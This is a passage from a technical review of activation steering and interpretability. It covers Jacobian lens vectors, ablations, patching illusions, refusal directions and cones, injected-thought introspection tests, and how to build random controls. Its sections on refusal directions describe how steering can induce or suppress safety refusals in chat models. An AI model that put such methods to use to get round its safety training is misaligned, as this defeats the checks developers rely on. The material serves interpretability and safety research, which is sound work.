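Because a lens vector is the direction that most raises a word's average score, it is not surprising that pushing along it makes the model more likely to say that word. The definition also favours directions with a high gain in general. As Ostrow and colleagues show, if $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular values and vectors of the average Jacobian, then

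$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i \cdot w_q)\, v_i$$

so each axis enters in proportion to its gain. Consider again the invented model with 40 axes of gain 10 and 4,056 axes of gain 0.1, and suppose the rows of its unembedding point in random directions. Its lens vectors would have about 99% of their squared length on the 40 strong axes and a gain of about 10, compared with about 1 for a random direction. That advantage would come entirely from how one constructs the vectors, and would not show that the model treats words in any special way.

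Several findings go beyond what the definition guarantees. In the two-step questions, the swapped concept, such as "spider", is an intermediate step towards the word the model outputs, such as "8". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This suggests that later layers used the concept to compute the answer, and that the swap did not work merely because the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector.

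A lens vector's influence also depends on the task, even when the text is the same. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and swapped the lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model called a Spanish passage French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the model must use other directions to decide which language to write in.

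The directions that best predict a model's output can differ from those that affect it most. The tuned lens, an older method, uses a linear map trained to predict the model's output from the activations at each layer. It predicts the next token much better than the Jacobian lens does. But on two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the tuned lens vector for the same concept.

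The lens also misses part of what the model uses. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts, 42 of 48 swaps produced the answer for the new country, but none of 48 swaps of number words produced the answer for the new number. The model may handle small numbers without the J-space, or its directions for numbers may not match any single token's lens vector.

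### Amplification by feed-forward blocks

To test how strongly the model responds to lens vectors at different layers, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's feed-forward block and measured the length of its output. In the middle layers, the output was about ten times as long for lens vectors as for isotropic random directions. This ratio was close to 1 in the early layers and fell again near the end. For the directions along which individual neurons in the previous layer write, the ratio to random directions stayed near 1 throughout, so the fact that the model writes along a direction is not enough to produce a large response.

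They also sorted SAE latents by how closely each one matched a small number of lens vectors. The model amplified the best-matching latents most and the bottom half about as much as random directions. In some layers, it amplified the top 1% of latents more than the lens vectors, which suggests that the lens only approximates the directions the model amplifies most. Most latents do not match the lens well. After the researchers excluded latents that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15% passed their threshold. The poor matches mostly tracked details such as syntax and formatting.

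The factor of ten is not quite a gain in this report's sense, because the researchers gave the block a direction on its own instead of adding it to a real activation. They caution that the response may differ in context. The random directions were also isotropic, so some of the factor could reflect the covariance of real activations. Lens vectors favour high-gain directions by construction, so some amplification is expected somewhere in the later layers.

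Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter control in a test of attention heads. They applied one random rotation to all the lens vectors, which changes where the vectors point but keeps their lengths and the angles between them. They then looked for heads that copy a set of directions faithfully from one token to another. They found a small group that did this for the real lens vectors, but no comparable group for the rotated ones. Lengths and angles alone therefore cannot explain why these heads copy the lens vectors faithfully.

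### Removing the most active lens directions

Swaps show the effect of inserting a concept. To test how much the model depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each token position, over a range of layers. They kept the components for any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the removal would affect reasoning more than the final choice of word.

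The intact model answered almost all two-step questions correctly, but removing the J-space over the widest range of layers reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. The removal changed predictions on ordinary text much less. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected, while translation, summarizing and writing sonnets became much worse. On mathematics problems, the model did much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps partly substitute for the J-space.

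General damage is unlikely to explain such an uneven pattern, although harder tasks may be more fragile under any disturbance. The researchers also removed random directions as a control. This control is weak unless the removals match in size, because ten random directions contain only about 0.2% of the squared length of an activation with 4,096 dimensions, while the ten most active lens vectors contain far more.

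In another experiment, they compared changes of the same size while models described their own stream of consciousness. Removing ten lens directions sharply reduced language about feelings and sensations in three Claude models. Other changes of the same size, at the same layers and positions, left such language near its normal level. This test concerned the style of the answers and not reasoning, but it shows that the size of the removal can't account for every effect.

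The ten directions differ from token to token, so the experiment does not identify ten dimensions that the model always needs. The procedure also removed only ten lens vectors at a time and left the rest in place, so the model's resilience on ordinary text does not show that the other dimensions would be enough by themselves.

### The low-variance remainder

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that models also depend on the many directions along which activations vary little. At each layer, Guda first set aside the unembedding direction of the token the model was about to predict. Principal component analysis of the rest gave a group of at most 12 directions along which prompts differed most, then a second small group. Activations varied little along each of the thousands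 of remaining dimensions.

Guda then rotated the part of the activation within one of these groups as the model generated text, changing that part's direction but not its length. Rotating the group with the highest variance changed the text immediately and often changed how the model interpreted its task. Rotating the second group changed the text only some tokens later and usually preserved the task. Rotating the large remainder also redirected the text, and Guda concludes that the model depends on this part of the activation at every step.

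This is evidence that the model needs more than a few high-variance dimensions, but it doesn't show that each low-variance direction is influential. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost any vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so the rotated part of the activation moves by about 1.4 times its length. That part may also contain much of the average activation, which is the same for all prompts and so adds nothing to the variance. Rotating it could therefore be a very large change, even though each of its dimensions varies little.

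Guda's result is compatible with sparse use of the J-space. The lens vectors span most of the residual stream in the middle layers, so a remainder that lacks only a couple of dozen dimensions probably contains most of the length of most lens vectors. Rotating the remainder would then scramble those vectors along with everything else in it. Rotating only the part of the remainder perpendicular to the currently active lens vectors could separate the two explanations.

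Guda also reports that the predicted token's direction is nearly perpendicular to the axes of greatest variance. This alone is weak evidence that models separate the two, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can change the output in the expected way even if the model does not ordinarily use the direction involved. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on prompt $B$ but copy part of an activation from prompt $A$. If they copy only the component along a unit vector $v$, the activation becomes

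$$a_B' = a_B + \left(v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B\right) v$$

Suppose that $v$ is an even mixture of two perpendicular directions, $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$. The activations of the two prompts differ along $v_{\text{disc}}$, but this direction is disconnected, meaning that no later part of the model responds to it. The direction $v_{\text{dorm}}$ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but the two prompts have almost the same component along it. If the activations differ by 4 along $v_{\text{disc}}$, the patch moves the activation by 2 along each direction. Only the movement along $v_{\text{dorm}}$ changes the answer. The model never used $v_{\text{dorm}}$ to distinguish the prompts, but the effect of the patch makes $v$ seem to carry the difference between them.

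Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside feed-forward networks by using gradient descent to search for a direction that had the desired effect when patched. Feed-forward networks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each network has 3,072 neurons that write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the network's output. The problem also arises in editing facts, because a small change to a layer's weights can alter the model's output about a fact even if that layer didn't store it.

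The direction might not be an illusion, because the layer could contain two real signals about the same property whose effects normally cancel. A patch that changed only one of them would then reveal something the model does represent. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two parts that exchange a signal would have to contain such a pair. They also argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to such illusions, and give an example in which further experiments confirmed that the model uses the direction they found there.

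The objection casts doubt on using a direction's effect to infer how the model normally works, but not on measurements of sensitivity. If a push along one direction changes the output more than an equal push along another, the model is more sensitive to the first direction, whether or not it uses that direction on ordinary text. The objection applies most to directions found by optimization, including Mack and Turner's steering vectors and the more than 800 vectors that make a model write code, because a search for large effects can find dormant directions. It applies less to contrastive directions, since a direction along which two sets of prompts hardly differ contributes little to the difference between their averages.

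Lens vectors avoid the simplest form of the illusion. If a direction has no effect on later layers for any prompt, its average Jacobian response is zero, and so is its dot product with every lens vector. A lens vector therefore cannot contain a fully disconnected part. It could still contain a part that is dormant on the current prompt, because the lens averages over many other texts. The swap from "spider" to "ant" shows that later layers can compute an answer from the "ant" vector, but not that the model ordinarily uses the "spider" vector this way. Removing lens vectors that are already active tests ordinary use more directly than inserting new ones.

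## Steered behaviour and random controls

People who steer models usually want a specific behaviour, such as refusing a request or answering in French. Measuring how far a direction moves the output doesn't establish whether it produces that behaviour.

Suppose we score one behaviour, such as how much the model favours "Sorry" over "Sure" as the first word of its answer, and $g$ is the gradient of that score at an activation with 4,096 dimensions. A small push $v$ changes the score by $g \cdot v$. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in size with any fixed direction, so it changes the score by about 1/64 as much as the best push of the same length, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. This would be true even if every direction had the same gain. If random pushes fail to produce a chosen behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model is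 less sensitive to them overall, because they might change the text just as much in other ways.

Luo and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula for small pushes:

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v \cdot g}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the KL divergence that the push causes, and $F = J^\top H J$ is the matrix from earlier that determines the KL of small pushes. At a fixed KL, the change in a behaviour depends only on how well the push aligns with it. A steering vector can change the behaviour more than a random vector of equal length because it has a higher gain, is better aligned with the behaviour, or both.

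### Making a model refuse harmless requests

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) concluded that a single direction controls this refusal. It is a contrastive direction, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to the activations made chat models refuse harmless instructions too.

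To induce refusal this way, a researcher usually chooses one layer, adds the vector there at every token position and lets the model generate a response. When asked for a recipe, the steered model might reply that it can't help. Refusal makes a good test case because chat models rarely refuse harmless requests, and randomly disrupting the activations is unlikely to produce a fluent refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead. Part of their objective rewarded a vector for making the model refuse harmless instructions. The resulting directions induced refusal more effectively than differences between averages did. The researchers then looked for whole sets of refusal directions, in the form of a cone:

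$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

The $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative because the reverse of a refusal direction could work against refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones.

A random vector is very unlikely to point close to any direction in a cone, even though the cone contains infinitely many. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 3.5% of its length in a given five-dimensional subspace, and the cone covers 1/32 of the directions in that subspace.

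The search for cones trained on random mixtures of directions within the cone, so it favoured directions that work together. This may explain why an even mixture of five perpendicular directions still works even if each feature has its own threshold, although the mixture pushes only 45% as far along each direction as a push of the same size along that direction alone. The result shows that models have some sets of directions that combine well, but not that most features combine this way.

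Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly activations in later layers pointed along the other. They then searched for directions without this side effect and found several, although each new one tended to be less effective. They conclude that several mechanisms contribute to refusal. Such a search can find pathways that the model rarely uses, but the researchers showed that changing the prompt alone can move activations along at least one of these directions.

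### One sufficient direction, several available ones

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably induce and suppress it, beyond which extra dimensions add little. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 contrasting pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

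For refusal that comes from safety training, a single direction induced refusal of harmless questions almost as well as a five-dimensional subspace did. Different extraction methods gave different vectors that worked about equally well. This agrees with the cones, because a model can have several directions that each produce a behaviour even though one is enough.

Even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as when a prompt tells the model to decline everything. Wang and colleagues built these subspaces from refusing and compliant answers to the same harmless questions. The main problem was that attempts to suppress refusal either failed or made the text less coherent. The activations came from the last token of a finished answer, where they may reflect what the model has just written more than what led it to refuse. Another method might therefore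 find a better direction, so these results don't prove that general refusal needs more than five dimensions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each category had its own direction, and similar categories had similar directions, but steering along any of them produced about the same trade-off between appropriate and excessive refusals. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests this is because the categories share a core of latents that produce refusal, while other latents affect its style.

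The number of refusal directions could therefore be one, five or eleven, depending on whether we count the directions that are sufficient, those that can be combined or those that differ between categories. We can't infer from any of these counts how many directions matter to the model as a whole. If thousands of behaviours each had a few directions of their own, together they could fill the activation space.

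### What random pushes do to text

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested 50 isotropic random directions at each of three layers of Gemma-3-4B to see whether any sufficiently large change to the activations could produce the effects of the SAE latents they were studying. They gave the random vectors lengths typical of those latents, added them at every token position, and also tested the negative of each vector. The twelve prompts asked about the model's identity, assigned it a role or requested a story. For each direction, a second language model checked 72 outputs, in six groups of twelve, for a consistent change. An effect counted as detectable if it appeared in at least ten of the twelve outputs in two or more groups.

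| Layer | Random directions with a detectable effect | Share of those with no consistent type of effect | Same share for selected latents | Assistant-inducing latents | Assistant-inducing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72% | 69% | 26% | 8 of 108 | 0 of 36 |
| 17 | 60% | 77% | 26% | 5 of 225 | 0 of 30 |
| 22 | 40% | 85% | 21% | 2 of 196 | 0 of 20 |

Most of the random directions with a detectable effect were incoherent, meaning that their effects differed between settings or were too slight to classify, not that their outputs were necessarily gibberish. Only 21 of the 150 random directions had a consistent, recognizable effect. About half of these changed layout, punctuation or grammar, and most of the others changed the tone, for example by making the text melancholic.

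None of the random directions was "Assistant-inducing", the label for latents that make a character or narrator talk like an AI assistant. If random directions had this effect as often as the selected latents did, we would expect to see it in three or four of the 86 random directions with a detectable effect. The chance of seeing none would be about 3%, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. Nearly all of this evidence comes from layer 9, because the effect was rare even among latents at the later layers. Danilov and colleagues also selected latents that were active in these settings, so assistant-like effects were probably more common among them than among latents in general.

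The contrast with random vectors is sharper for a more specific behaviour. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. They averaged the differences between the copies' activations and the original model's, then used this average as a direction to steer the original while asking it to choose an animal. At the best layer, with a steering vector about 93% as long as a typical activation, the model mentioned owls in 98.3% of its answers. A random vector of the same length produced owls in at most 3.7% of answers at any layer.

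They also made a decoy by subtracting one dolphin direction from another computed from different prompts. In a test at another layer, the decoy broke the text in 16.2% of outputs, about as often as a vector running from dolphins to owls, at 17.0%. The dolphin-to-owl vector reliably produced owls, but the decoy never produced them in more than 1.3% of answers when they steered with it at each layer in turn. They counted only owls, however, so a random vector that made the model prefer foxes would have appeared to do nothing.

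Raj similarly found that steering vectors changed behaviour scores substantially more than random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, or vectors with matched KL divergence, across seven behaviours in four models.

Concept vectors and random vectors can also be compared by how often a model notices them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. With a concept vector at strength 2, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. Random vectors had no such effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

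The concept itself may not explain all of this difference. Reversed concept vectors have no obvious meaning, but at strength 4 the model detected them about as often as the originals. Both kinds of vector lie along directions in which real activations vary, whereas isotropic random vectors mostly do not.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models can report where an injection occurred. With random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, Qwen3-4B gave the correct position in 0.84% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 6.71% and Gemma-3-12B in 0%, far below the rates for concept vectors. The models reported an injection no more often with random vectors than with no injection.

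### Why some concept directions fail

A vector made from examples of a concept can also fail to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the activations used to build the vector. They tested six models on 38 datasets and defined steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rises as the push grows. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

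$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and the traces measure how much activations vary within each class. The ratio is high when the classes are well separated. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. The agreement between the individual pair differences and their average was almost as good a predictor of steerability.

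Noise in the examples can partly explain this. If the examples vary independently, the average difference across $n$ pairs has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/(n\,\text{SNR})}$ with the true difference between the classes, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. For 100 pairs, the similarity is 0.95 when the SNR is 0.1 and 0.30 when it is 0.001. In the second case, most of the steering vector is noise, so it behaves partly like a matched random direction.

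Bhattarai and Alhanai also built synthetic activations with a known feature direction in superposition. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how well the average difference recovered the true direction, but only weakly with the number of other features. Less noise improves both the ratio and the recovery, so we should expect the strong correlation, but it still supports the view that many steering vectors fail because they point in the wrong direction.

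More examples would reduce random noise, but they would not help if a behaviour has no single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that behaviours are harder to steer when their positive and negative examples overlap along the steering direction. Its explanation is that one straight direction can be a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The thesis also built vectors from seven types of prompt, which pointed in different directions but had similar average effects, much like the different refusal directions that worked equally well.

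Steering that works at one layer can also fail at another. Steering toward owls worked in 98.3% of cases at layer 26 but produced owls in at most 2% of answers at layers 1 to 20, even though Vo and colleagues recomputed the direction at each layer and scaled the push to that layer's activations. The trait was already measurable in the trained models' activations at those earlier layers, so detecting a concept at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering will work there.

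Some directions have larger effects than random ones for reasons other than the behaviour they are meant to steer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* measured steering with different ways of encoding the answers to a question, and standardized the effects against five random vectors of equal length. The average effect was 4.94 with the original encoding but zero with the reversed one. This suggests that the vectors partly affected the answer labels rather than the behaviour. A comparison with random vectors alone wouldn't reveal this, since random vectors wouldn't be expected to favour either label.

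### When random pushes do change behaviour

Random vectors can have large effects if they are long enough. Luo and colleagues scaled every vector to give a KL divergence of about 0.1, then measured how much each one reduced flattery in Qwen3-14B, with higher scores meaning less flattery. The steering vector raised the score by 4.23. One in twenty isotropic random vectors raised it by more than 2.35, over half as much, although they were almost perpendicular to the steering vector.

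Unequal gains can explain why the random vectors had as large an effect as they did. A random push acts mainly through its components along a few strong axes, and some of those axes are likely to affect flattery. If all directions had equal gains and the steering vector were close to the best one for flattery, random vectors would have had a much smaller effect. Flattery may also be a behaviour that many kinds of disturbance can shift.

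A push has more effect when it is repeated across tokens. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token, while many of the experiments that found plateaus pushed only one. When attention averages over 100 earlier tokens, identical pushes keep their full size, but independent random pushes would shrink to about a tenth. Repetition probably contributed to the high rate of detectable effects in Gemma, where Danilov and colleagues used strong pushes at every token.

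The effect of a random push also depends on the behaviour being tested. Random pushes are more likely to disrupt a skill that needs several exact steps than to produce a particular new behaviour, because many different changes to the output can make a model get an arithmetic problem wrong, but very few will make it choose an owl. Random steering can sometimes affect safety behaviour too. *Angular Steering* (2025) found little or no effect from steering in a random plane in five of six models, which implies a clearer effect in the sixth.

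### What a sound control needs

A random control must move activations as far as the steering vector does. The random planes in *Angular Steering* may not do this. Rotating an activation within a plane changes only the part of it that lies in that plane. In 4,096 dimensions, a random plane typically contains about 2% of an activation's length, so even a half-turn moves the activation by only about 4% of its length. A plane built from a concept can contain much more. Researchers should check how far each activation actually moved and preferably test vectors of several lengths, since random vectors may affect the output only when they are longer.

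The control should also share the statistics of real activations. Flipping the signs of pair differences achieves this, but can leave much of the steering direction in place. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine similarity between a sign-flipped vector and the original has a typical size of

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

where $d_i$ are the pair differences, $u$ is the unit steering vector and rms is the root mean square. Adding more pairs does not reduce $A$ in general. A high value means that the pairs agree, which is also a sign that the vector will steer reliably. The better a steering vector is by this measure, the more its sign-flipped controls tend to resemble it. In Qwen3-14B, only 4 of 320 sign-flipped vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A decoy such as the difference between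 two dolphin directions avoids most of this problem, because it follows the same method without including the target concept.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds a check that a direction's effect is specific to its concept. A direction for Paris should raise the probability of Paris relative to Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither.

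Behavioural tests need many random draws. Isotropic random vectors have similar gains, so a few may be enough to estimate their typical KL, but their effects on a particular behaviour vary much more and can have either sign. For small pushes, the average effect over many draws will be close to zero in almost any model, so it is a poor benchmark for a steering vector. A better test counts the draws whose effect is at least as large as the steering vector's. With $n$ draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which is 17% for 5 draws and about 5% for 20. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three kinds of control at a 1% threshold. After correcting for three comparisons, 100 draws of each could not give a low enough p-value, so they used 320.

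Finally, researchers need to measure coherence separately from the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence scores averaged 49.3 for steered text and about 88 for prompted text. A behaviour score alone can mislead, as Vo and colleagues' results show. They built one owl direction by contrasting owl prompts with neutral ones. When the push was 46% as long as a typical activation, 67% of answers contained owls, and 23% of the owl answers they graded were degraded. At 70% of the typical length, the owl rate was almost unchanged, but 97% of the graded owl answers were degraded. With an even longer push, the owl rate fell to 14% because the text was too broken for the test to detect owls.

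Wang and colleagues count a steered response as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended change, and they also report how often responses are incoherent. A steered model can lose abilities even when its text stays coherent. Raj chose steering strengths that preserved accuracy on three benchmarks, but some of these interventions still damaged abilities that the benchmarks did not cover.
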